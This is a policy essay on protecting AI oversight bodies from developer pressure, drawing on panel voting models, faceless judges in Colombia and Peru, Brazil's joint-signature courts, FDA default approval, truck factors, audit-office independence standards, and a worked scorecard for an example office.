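Threatening all five members of a panel is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 125, five times the threshold for one official. Approaching only three members would cost less, but all three would have to give in, which happens one time in eight, so the threshold would rise to 300. A more patient group could approach members one at a time and stop once three had given in or three had refused. It would need about four approaches on average, and the threshold would fall to 103.

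If the prize is 1,000, however, the group will still try, and it is as likely to sway a majority of this panel as one official. A panel lowers the chance of success only if each member is more likely to resist than to give in. If each member had a one-in-five chance of giving in, the group would get its majority about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single official. Setting up a panel is therefore no reason for an office to cut its spending on legal defence and security.

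Requiring more votes for a release also makes it harder to force but easier to block. A competitor or someone who opposes AI altogether might want to block a release. The table assumes that members under no pressure vote correctly, and that each group approaches however many members suit it best.

| Votes needed for a release | Smallest prize worth trying to force a bad release | Smallest prize worth trying to block a good release |
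|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 125 | 125 |
| 4 of 5 | 333 | 73 |
| 5 of 5 | 2,000 | 25 |

Only a unanimity requirement would deter a developer with 1,000 to gain. It would also make a release easier to block, so whether it is worthwhile depends on whether a mistaken delay or a mistaken release would do more harm. A mistaken delay can often be corrected a few weeks later, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet.

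### When five members share one fear

These calculations assume that the group must separately punish each member who refuses. In practice, one public punishment may frighten many people at once, as in the campaign against Colombian mayors that Dal Bó and colleagues describe.

Suppose the group punishes only one of the members who refuse, but each member fears this as much as if she were certain to be the one. Because the group carries out at most one punishment, it threatens harm of about 7 instead of 5 and offers smaller bribes. Its expected cost falls from 62.5 to about 35, and the threshold from 125 to about 70. If the group already made an example of someone on an earlier panel, it may not need to punish anyone this time.

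Members are also less independent if they all work for the same employer, which could threaten all five jobs by announcing a restructuring. A panel with members from different institutions, such as a university, a public institute and another regulator, is harder to threaten this way.

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who helped develop the model of threats, also showed in 2007 that an outsider may be able to buy a committee's decision for almost nothing. The outsider promises each member a large reward if her vote is decisive and a tiny one if it is not. A member who expects the others to accept thinks her vote will change nothing, so she takes the tiny reward. If everyone reasons like this, the vote is unanimous, no single vote is decisive, and the outsider never pays a large reward.

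This tactic works on members who care more about the outcome than about how they vote. It would be less reliable against a panel with some members who can never give in, because the remaining votes might then be decisive. It also requires the outsider to know how each member voted, which is a strong argument for keeping individual votes secret.

### Faceless judges in Colombia and Peru

Colombia went much further and hid judges' identities. According to the Seattle Post-Intelligencer's *Colombia's 'Faceless Judges' Fear Revenge As Names Go Public* (1999), 278 judges and magistrates were murdered there between 1979 and 1991. The government responded with special courts in which judges sat behind one-way mirrors, spoke through voice distorters and signed documents with a number.

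A Los Angeles Times reporter interviewed one such judge in Cali for *Searching for Justice Behind the Two-Way Mirror* (1991), then asked to meet the speaker. The robotic male voice turned out to belong to two young women. They did not mind if traffickers discovered who the judges were, as long as nobody could tell which judge had which case. Cali had eight to ten of these judges, so a trafficker would have had to threaten all of them to be sure of reaching the right one.

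The special courts convicted up to 70% of defendants, compared with less than 10% in ordinary courts, and Colombia's chief prosecutor said in 1999 that nobody had murdered a faceless judge since 1991. But the judges also had other protection, including 18 bodyguards for one of them, and the big drug cartels collapsed during those years. Most of the early defendants were middlemen and contract killers. The high conviction rate is also a poor measure of the courts' success, because they made it hard for innocent people to defend themselves.

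Gustavo Sastoque Alfonso, an administrative employee of the prosecution service, received a 40-year sentence for murdering a former guerrilla leader. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report No. 114/25, Case 12.491, Gustavo Sastoque Alfonso* (2025), one anonymous witness first said he had not seen exactly who fired and recognised nobody in the photographs. Four months later he picked out Sastoque, explaining that he knew "by references" that Sastoque was the gunman. The commission concluded that trial by faceless judges and prosecutors had violated Sastoque's right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, but it did not rule on whether he was guilty.

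Peru's faceless courts included military tribunals that tried civilians for treason. In 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that defendants could not assess their judges' competence without knowing who the judges were. The law also barred these judges from recusing themselves.

In *Mr. Manuel Francisco Becerra Barney v. Colombia* (2006), the UN Human Rights Committee also ruled in favor of a former education minister convicted by faceless judges. The Committee based its decision on the lack of an oral hearing where he could appear and question the main witness, so the case is weaker evidence against anonymity itself.

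The Colombian courts also took on far more cases than their original purpose justified, eventually some 30,000. A critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia* said that powerful criminals could get around the system while peasants from war zones faced terrorism charges based on testimony from witnesses they never saw. Colombia abolished faceless judges in June 1999. The think tank México Evalúa (2025) criticises a bill to introduce them in Mexico.

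A developer has a weaker claim to know an AI evaluator's name than a defendant has to know his judge's, because an evaluator does not send anyone to prison. But the developer still has a legitimate interest in knowing whether the evaluator owns shares in a competitor. An office could publish the names of all its evaluators without saying who handled which case, and have an independent official check each assignment for conflicts of interest. This would not work when evaluators test a model at the developer's premises, where its staff can see who they are.

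### Brazil's shared signatures

Brazil's *Lei nº 12.694, de 24 de julho de 2012* lets a judge in an organised crime case call in two colleagues for a particular decision, such as an arrest or a sentence. The judge must explain in writing what puts him at risk, and a computer then draws the two colleagues by lot from other criminal judges. The three may meet in secret. All of them must sign the decision and its reasons, but the published version must not mention any disagreement, so the public knows who the judges were but not how each one voted.

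The lottery makes it hard to threaten a majority in advance. The joint signature also makes punishment less useful, because a gang cannot tell who refused. If it attacks all three judges, it may hurt someone who did what it wanted, which gives the next judge less reason to comply. Bribes have the same problem, since a judge can take the money, vote against the gang and blame the other two.

Defendants know who judged them and can object to a judge with a conflict of interest, which solves the main problem with faceless courts. But they cannot find out whether one of the judges would have acquitted them, which might have helped an appeal. *A (in)constitucionalidade parcial da Lei 12.694/12* (Morais da Rosa and Jacobo Leite, 2022) questions whether the law is fully constitutional. México Evalúa separates Brazil less clearly from its neighbours, counting a 2019 arrangement in Rio de Janeiro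 as an example of faceless justice.

Since a 2019 amendment, Brazilian courts have also been able to set up permanent panels for cases involving armed criminal groups. A judge no longer has to declare that he feels threatened to get help, but a gang knows in advance which court will hear its case. It is unclear whether either version has reduced attacks on judges. For an AI office, a lottery among qualified evaluators combined with joint signatures seems a good compromise, if enough people are qualified. If only three people understand tests for biological weapons, drawing three names by lot protects nobody because it always selects the same three people.

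### Thresholds that trigger action automatically

An office can also decide in advance what will follow from a test result. Suppose it rules that a model cannot go on sale if it gives useful help with a biological weapon in 10 or more of 100 attempts. If the model gives such help in 12, nobody needs the courage to refuse, and threatening the evaluator afterwards achieves nothing. Dal Bó and colleagues' model supports such rules, because officials who can grant less attract less pressure, and abler people are then willing to take the job. They acknowledge that able people may also like discretion, in which case fixed rules would make the job less attractive to them.

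The pressure then moves to whoever writes the rule or runs the test. If the model's true rate is 12%, chance will produce a result below 10 in about 23% of tests. A developer that can demand repeat tests until the model passes has a 72% chance of at least one pass in five attempts. The rule therefore has to fix the number of tests in advance and count all of them. Someone also has to define "useful help" before the results are known, or people will argue over how to score each answer instead.

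Fixed thresholds also miss dangers that nobody thought of. A model might pass every biological test and still be very good at deceiving its users. An automatic rule should therefore be able to stop a release but never approve one by itself, so that evaluators can still object on other grounds.

### When silence means consent

What happens if the overseer does nothing can matter more than who decides. In the US before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the FDA gave a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey, an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She found the safety data inadequate. The company called and visited her repeatedly and complained to her superiors, but she kept sending the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still sending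 it back when doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects.

This worked because Kelsey was unusually persistent. A tired, ill or frightened reviewer could have let the drug through by missing one deadline. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a new drug has needed the FDA's explicit approval.

If silence counts as consent, developers can get models released without review by giving the overseer more work than it can handle. Suppose the example office has 600 hours a month for release reviews, each review takes 300 hours, and developers submit five models in one month. If releases go ahead after 30 days unless the office objects, three models reach the public without a review. If every release needs the office's approval, those three wait, the last of them for another month and a half. Developers then have a reason to submit fewer models, explain them better and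 support a larger budget for the office.

Losing an evaluator to threats, resignation or dismissal helps a developer if the evaluator's absence counts as approval, but delays the developer's own product if it counts as rejection.

Withholding approval by default can also be abused. An office could delay an application out of caution, laziness or sympathy for a competitor, and an opponent of AI could stop every release by wearing down the reviewers. Deadlines are still useful, but if the office misses one, the case should go to another panel or a court instead of the model being approved automatically. The office should also have to publish how many cases are overdue and why.

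### Who has to approve an AI release

Current AI laws impose some duties automatically but mostly allow release by default. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts as posing systemic risk unless the company persuades the Commission otherwise, so the extra duties that follow don't depend on an official daring to impose them. But the company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. The Commission can order the company to restrict or withdraw it later, but staff must first notice a problem, build a case and withstand the company's objections.

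California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish their safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but no state official has to approve the release. In both places, if the regulator is exhausted, releases continue.

Companies' written frameworks can be stricter. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for models that reach "High" dangerous capability, and during development too for those that reach "Critical". The company's decision in August 2026 to slow its next model over cyberattack risks suggests that such thresholds can affect what a company does.

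Someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the 2025 version, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides whether to accept it. A board committee oversees the process. The decision can therefore rest with one person who is also responsible for the company's revenue, even though the threshold is fixed.

A developer could change this without any new law. It could require four of five panel members to approve a release, with at least two of the five from outside the company, and configure its systems to require four digital signatures before publishing a model. If a member resigned or the company dismissed her, all four remaining members would have to sign. The chief executive could still block a release that the panel had approved, but could not overrule the panel's refusal. Executives who want a release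 could get around the panel if they could appoint its members or change the software, so they should have neither power.

### Speed and responsibility

Panels take more staff time than single deciders. Suppose the example office makes 30 release decisions a year and each requires 16 hours of reading. One decider would need 480 hours a year, while a panel of five would need 2,400. The difference is just over one full-time job. An office of 40 can spare that time for its most important decisions, but convening five people for each of the 1,000 outputs it receives every week would be impractical.

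Emergencies are harder because a panel may need days to meet while a released model is causing harm. The office can let any one of its four managers suspend access to a model for 72 hours, after which the suspension ends unless the panel extends it. Someone who wanted to prevent a suspension would have to silence all four managers. If each had a 50% chance of giving in, independently of the others, threatening all four would work one time in 16. Letting one manager act alone makes a mistaken suspension more likely, but the developer loses at most three days, and the manager has to justify the suspension in writing.

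The objection about responsibility is partly right, because when five people sign, each can tell herself that the others read the evidence carefully. Asking every member to write down her own view before the discussion would make this harder and also show whether the chair had simply persuaded the others to agree. A group can also answer questions about its work. In June 1990 the Italian parliament's Antimafia Commission questioned the Palermo magistrates about delays in their investigations. According to Scaturro, the minutes stayed secret until 2021, which protected the speakers but kept the public from judging their answers.

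A panel overseeing AI could publish its joint reasons immediately and its members' individual votes after perhaps five years. An auditor or court could open the record sooner if it suspected corruption. A developer could still take revenge once the votes were published, but it could not promise a member a quick reward or punishment for her vote.

Fixed rules can also make it unclear who is responsible, because an official can blame the rule for a bad result. So the people who set a threshold should sign it and explain it publicly before the release of any company's model depends on it. Some exceptions will be necessary, for example when a test turns out to be faulty. But if one director can grant them, she becomes the person worth threatening, so an exception should need at least as many votes as a release.

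## Checking whether an oversight body would withstand pressure

An auditor can test in advance whether an oversight body would keep working under pressure. This takes four steps: counting how many departures would stop each function, tracking a few indicators over time, rehearsing a crisis, and comparing the body with an existing standard. The auditor should be an outsider whose future work does not depend on the body's director or the companies it oversees.

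### Counting the departures that stop a function

A software project's truck factor is the number of people who would have to quit, or be hit by a truck, before the project is in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used each file's history to work out who knew it well enough to maintain it. They then removed the person who knew the most files, then the next, until more than half the files had no one left who knew them. This took one removal in 34% of the projects, two in another 31%, and 57 in the core of the Linux operating system.

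A project with a low count may still survive losing these people. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether such a loss would cause trouble, those from 24 projects agreed and those from 27 disagreed, mostly because someone else could take over. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) summarises a later study of 1,932 popular projects, of which 16% had been abandoned. New developers rescued 128 of those, but the other 187 did not recover. An oversight function may also recover eventually, but a few weeks' interruption could give an AI developer enough time to release a model.

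For an oversight body, the auditor lists the people who can find a fault, judge how serious it is, decide what to do, enforce the decision and tell the public. If n people can perform a function and it needs k of them, it stops after n − k + 1 departures. In the example office, the count might look like this:

| Function | Who can perform it | Number needed | Departures that stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
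| Finding a fault (biological weapons tests) | 3 evaluators | 1 | 3 |
| Judging how serious it is | 2 senior evaluators | 1 | 2 |
| Deciding on a release | A panel of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Enforcing the decision | 1 lawyer with court experience | 1 | 1 |
| Telling the public | The director and a deputy | 1 | 2 |

Enforcement is the weak point, because the office could find a dangerous fault, vote against the release and then have nobody able to defend that decision in court. At 15% annual turnover, a function that only one person can perform has a 15% chance of losing that person within a year. If two people can perform it, the chance of losing both is about 2%, and with three it is about 0.3%. These figures assume that people leave for unrelated reasons, but a developer can remove all three at once by recruiting or frightening the whole team.

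A project's truck factor is the number of people whose departure would stall it. Avelino and colleagues first calculated a truck factor of 250 for Homebrew, a tool for installing software, because thousands of people had contributed small installation recipes. When they excluded the recipes, the figure fell to 2. An oversight body could overestimate its own truck factor in the same way by counting everyone who has ever helped with a test.

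The same person may also be listed as a senior evaluator, a panel member and the deputy who speaks to the press, which can hide how much an office depends on them. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) analysed 189.9 million software projects and merged the names of developers who had worked under more than one. This raised the share of projects that depend on a single person from 90.15% to 96.48%. The auditor should therefore also go through the staff one by one and note every function that each departure would weaken.

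Finally, a name on a document is becoming weaker evidence that the person understands it. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that AI-written code undermines measures like the truck factor, which assume that people understand what they wrote. Similarly, an evaluator who signed an AI-drafted test report may be unable to repeat the test. The auditor can check this by asking her to run part of it while her more experienced colleague is on holiday. The Alliance for Election Excellence's *Certification Quick Start Guide* (2026) sets a milder requirement for US election offices, which must give a specific example of how they train staff to cover for one another.

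### A commission without commissioners

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which sets voluntary standards for voting machines, shows how departures can stop a decision-making body from acting. It has four seats and needs three votes for official business, so it can't act if two members leave. One commissioner resigned in April 2026. In July, President Trump dismissed two others and the last one resigned, according to Roll Call's *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members* (2026), though other accounts say he removed all three.

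The Institute for Responsive Government's *Response and Analysis to Election Assistance Commissioners' Removal* (2026) sets out which functions stop without commissioners and which continue. Staff can still certify voting machines under existing standards, pay out grants and hold public meetings. They cannot adopt new standards or hear appeals from manufacturers whose machines have lost certification. The executive director now runs the agency, but staff cannot appoint a new one. If the director leaves, the general counsel is next in line, followed by two other officials.

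An AI office in this position could continue its old tests but not approve a new one, and its tests would go out of date much faster than standards for voting machines. The auditor should therefore ask what staff may do if the whole panel has gone, and who can appoint replacements. It is a bad sign if only the panel itself can appoint them.

### Indicators and their innocent causes

The count describes the office on one day. Indicators can show whether the office is getting weaker, but each can also look bad for harmless reasons. The thresholds below are starting points for the example office, not established limits.

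| Indicator | Bad value | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents logged | None in a year, or far fewer than staff report in an anonymous survey | The office published nothing controversial that year |
| Sick leave | Half as much again as two years ago | One long illness, or a bad flu season |
| Vacancies | Four or more of the 24 evaluator posts empty | The office has just received money for new posts |
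| Evaluators with three years' experience there | Under half | The office is new or has grown quickly |
| Time per review | Down by a fifth, with more planted faults missed | Harder planted faults and easier ordinary cases |
| Decisions reversed after complaints | Several reversals, nearly all in favour of one developer | One faulty test affected all of those decisions |
| Cases dropped | Many more for one developer, or after a lawsuit | The developer fixed the problems |

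The incident log misses people who are afraid because of what happened to someone else. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 52% of election officials were concerned about the safety of their colleagues and staff, although far fewer had received a threat themselves. An oversight body should therefore use an anonymous survey to ask staff about their safety concerns as well as any threats they have received.

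Small numbers make several of these indicators unreliable. If one person in an office of 40 is ill for half a year, about 110 working days, average sick leave rises by 2.75 days. The median hardly changes, so it is the better figure to track.

Dropped cases need even more care. Suppose the office normally drops one case in five, but has dropped four of its ten cases against a particular developer. Four or more drops out of ten would happen by chance about 12% of the time. If the office has ten cases a year against each of six developers, at least one developer would reach that number in more than half of all years, even if no one gave in to pressure. The auditor should therefore read those four files, but the number alone doesn't show that anyone was afraid. In each file the auditor should look for the evidence that changed the evaluator's mind, and its date. If an evaluator dropped a case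 the day after a call from the developer's lawyer, with no new test result, the auditor should ask why.

A very low reversal rate can also be a bad sign. The office may be making excellent decisions, or it may be avoiding any that a developer would contest.

### How election offices rehearse

Election offices practise with tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis. The EAC's *Election Scenario Test Deck* (2026) makes this simple enough for a staff meeting. Someone draws a card and reads out the scenario. The group discusses which policies apply, what it must decide now, what resources it needs and who controls them, what information the decision-makers need, and whom to tell. Afterwards, they discuss what they learned and what to add to their procedures.

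The original deck from the EAC (2024) has 50 scenarios, including white powder in an envelope, protesters blocking staff from entering a counting centre, and a squirrel cutting off the power. In some, staff cannot reach the office, but none involves a resignation or a lawsuit. An AI office can use the same method but has to write its own scenarios.

In a 2020 exercise, the Bipartisan Policy Center asked officials what they would do if a whole election office had to quarantine two days before Election Day (Talking Points Memo's *What If The Elections Office Has To Quarantine?*). In the training slides in *Safe and Secure Elections*, participants answer each scenario from six perspectives, including their personal security, what they would tell staff, and what they should have prepared.

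Who takes part in an exercise also matters. About 50 people attended a four-hour election security exercise in Alexandria, Virginia, in October 2026, including police, election officials, city lawyers, emergency dispatchers and IT staff (Belmore 2026, *Alexandria police host election security exercise ahead of Nov. 3*). The organisers invited a reporter only to the introductions because the scenarios involved sensitive security material, so outsiders can't tell how well the participants did. An auditor of an AI office should insist on watching the scenarios.

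Some officials also prepare documents in advance. Before the 2026 midterms, Nevada's secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, was assembling court filings, leaving blanks for the names of the parties and the court, according to Votebeat's *Election officials across the country prepare to fight potential Trump administration intervention* (2026). An AI office could draft an objection to a subpoena, a request to postpone a release, and a letter appointing a temporary investigator.

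### A rehearsal for the example office

In this exercise, a developer sues the lead investigator, two of her colleagues resign, and the developer plans to release its model in a week. The office acts out the week in one morning. About 12 people take part, including the director, the panel and the second evaluator on the case. An outsider plays the developer.

| Day in the exercise | News | What the office has to do |
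|---|---|---|
| Monday | The investigator receives a claim for damages at home, and her lawyer tells her not to discuss the case | Notify its lawyer and insurer that day, and find the complete case file without her help |
| Tuesday | Two of the three evaluators who can test for biological weapons resign with immediate effect | Work out which tests it can still finish, and close the leavers' accounts |
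| Wednesday | The developer says the investigator is now biased and demands her removal | Give a reasoned answer from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit |
| Thursday | A journalist asks whether the office is collapsing | Reply accurately without revealing the developer's secrets |
| Friday | The developer asks for a decision | Decide on the evidence it has, and record what nobody tested |

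Tuesday's problem is mainly a shortage of specialist time. Suppose the remaining tests require 90 hours of specialist work, and each specialist can do 30 hours a week. Three people would finish in time, but the one who remains will complete only a third of the work by Friday. The office can ask for two more weeks, call in former staff or borrow specialists from another country's institute. It fails the exercise if it rushes through all the tests in 30 hours and reports them as complete, or if its rules let the release go ahead when it misses the deadline.

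Wednesday's demand to remove the investigator is harder to answer. The developer may have a point, since an investigator being sued for her savings could be angry, or tempted to settle. But if the office removes every investigator a developer sues, developers can choose their investigators by suing the ones they dislike. The office could reasonably keep her on the case, let her continue working once her lawyer agrees, and have a colleague with no stake in the lawsuit check her conclusions.

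The auditor should time the important tasks. Watching the second evaluator open the file after 20 minutes is much stronger evidence than being told "We would find the file." The office should lock the investigator's account during the exercise so that nobody can rely on it. The morning's exercise takes about 48 working hours, plus preparation. If the office fails a task, it should repeat that part within two months.

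A rehearsal tests procedures and knowledge, but not courage. Participants know the lawsuit is invented, so those who confidently refuse the developer's demand in the exercise may behave differently when their own savings are at risk.

### Independence standards for national audit offices

No established standard covers everything an AI oversight body needs, but national audit offices have a similar problem. They examine how governments spend money, while those same governments often control their budgets and appointments. INTOSAI, their international organisation, set out eight principles in 2007. The current version is INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), where SAI stands for "supreme audit institution". In plain words, an audit office should have:

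- a law that spells out its independence, and that people follow in practice;
- leaders with long, fixed terms and legal immunity for their normal work, whom the government cannot appoint or remove on its own;
- a broad mandate and freedom to choose what to examine;
- unrestricted access to information;
- the right and duty to report on its work;
- control over the content and timing of its reports;
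- a way to check whether anyone acts on its recommendations;
- enough money and staff, under its own control.

INTOSAI accepts that no audit office meets all the detailed provisions.

The World Bank turned these ideas into ten questions, each worth 1 point for full compliance, 0.5 for partial and 0 otherwise. For example, an office gets full marks for appointments if the legislature confirms its head, and none if a president or prime minister alone chooses that person without a formal, transparent competition. The World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions Independence Index 2021 Global Synthesis Report* (2021) gives results for 118 countries. The average score was 7.01 out of 10, and only Seychelles and South Africa scored 10. Offices scored lowest on control over their money and staff, and just 22 got full marks for staffing. The World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a follow-up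 covering 120 countries, found the same two weaknesses.

Most of this applies well to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute would lose points for access because its access to models depends on the companies' cooperation. But the principles are about the institution and its leaders. The guarantees of tenure and immunity don't extend to ordinary auditors, and neither the declaration nor the index covers staff health, workload or harassment. Under the World Bank's guidance, unfilled posts don't automatically count against an office. An audit office could therefore get full marks even if its staff were exhausted and a fifth of its posts were vacant.

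The index also gives China and Russia "high" grades, though few people would expect an audit office in either country to embarrass the national leadership. Its assessors were supposed to consider actual practice as well as the law. Because the index simply adds up points, an office whose head was unlawfully removed within the past three years loses only the point for the legal framework. It could still score 9, which is also "high".

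OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) finds that legal safeguards are not enough. Of the main factors that audit offices said strengthened their independence, 58% were informal, such as trust, professional norms and relationships with other institutions. Attempts to weaken an office often begin with attacks on its credibility. These are the offices' own opinions, and an office may overrate the value of its reputation. Still, an auditor assessing an oversight body can usefully ask which organisations would publicly defend it, and whether they have ever done so.

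### Scoring the example office

The scorecard combines the four steps and adds the subjects that the audit standards omit. The results are invented.

| Question | Pass mark | Example office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures that stop the weakest function | At least 2 | 1 | Fail |
| Evaluators with three years' experience there | At least 50% | 60% | Pass |
| Dropped cases that an outside reader would also have dropped | At least 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Pass |
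| Time for a colleague to take over a case in the rehearsal | One working day | Three hours | Pass |
| Appointment and removal of the director | No single person controls either | A minister controls both | Fail |
| Funding | The office can appeal to the legislature | It can | Pass |
| Access to models | A legal right | A legal right | Pass |
| Health | Counselling that managers cannot monitor | An outside therapist | Pass |
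| Workload | A cap, and a right to refuse the surplus | A cap only | Fail |
| People who report threats or abuse in a survey and also logged them | At least 75% | 4 of 10 | Fail |

The office passes six of the ten items, but the total means very little, because having a good therapist does not make up for having only one lawyer who can go to court. Each failed item needs its own remedy and a date for the next check.

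The office should start by having a second lawyer work alongside the current one on the next case. It can also agree on a right to refuse surplus work before developers send their next models. Changing how the director is appointed probably requires a new law, so the office may fail that check for years. Until then, it can reduce the damage a compliant director could do, for example by letting evaluators publish test results without the director's approval.

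### How people game the scores

A manager judged on this scorecard can improve her score without making the office any stronger. She can name a deputy for every function, whether or not the deputy can do the work. If sick leave counts against her, she can make ill people feel guilty about staying at home. She can also fill vacancies by hiring anyone who applies, and hide dropped cases by relabeling them "paused".

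Pairing the indicators makes them harder to game. Filling posts with beginners improves the vacancy figure but lowers the share of experienced staff. Faster reviews look less impressive if the evaluators miss more planted faults. The auditor should also choose, at short notice, which files to read and which deputy to test. A case should count as dropped if nobody has worked on it for three months, whatever its label. Managers have less reason to cheat if a bad score leads to help for the office instead of a cut in their pay.

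Publishing the scorecard creates a different risk, because it reveals which people are most worth threatening. If one lawyer handles all enforcement, for example, a developer could learn whom to sue or recruit. The office can safely publish the lines on funding, appointment and access, since anyone can look those up in the law. Only the auditor and a small supervisory board should see the staff counts for each function until the office has fixed any weakness they show.

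### Whether a quiet office is safe or cowed

An office with no threats, lawsuits or complaints may be safe. It may also have stopped doing anything that would provoke them.

Evidence from audit offices suggests that oversight bodies can face interference without raising an alert. These offices can report threats to their independence through an international alert mechanism, which had received 48 reports by the end of 2025, according to IDI (2026), the INTOSAI body that supports them. Yet in a global survey of 166 offices, at least 40%, or more than 60, reported major interference in carrying out their budgets (OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions*). Some may have considered an international alert excessive for a budget dispute, but counting only alerts would badly underestimate the problem.

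A year without a logged incident can justify a closer look at an office, but it doesn't show that the office has been intimidated. Suppose one office in five is intimidated, and that an intimidated office has an 80% chance of logging no incidents in a year, compared with 30% for a safe one. Among 100 offices, 16 intimidated ones and 24 safe ones would then log none. An office with no logged incidents would therefore have a 40% chance of being intimidated, which is twice the starting figure, but it would still be more likely to be safe. The starting percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often safe offices log no incidents.

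The auditor can also take 20 borderline cases the office has decided, remove the names of the developers and evaluators, and have evaluators at another institute decide them again. If they object to ten releases and the office objected to two, the office may be afraid, or the other institute may be stricter. Including cases from before the office became quiet helps to separate these explanations. If the two institutes agree on the older cases but not on the recent ones, the office has probably changed. It may have adopted a new policy for good reasons, in which case someone should be able to produce the document that explains it.
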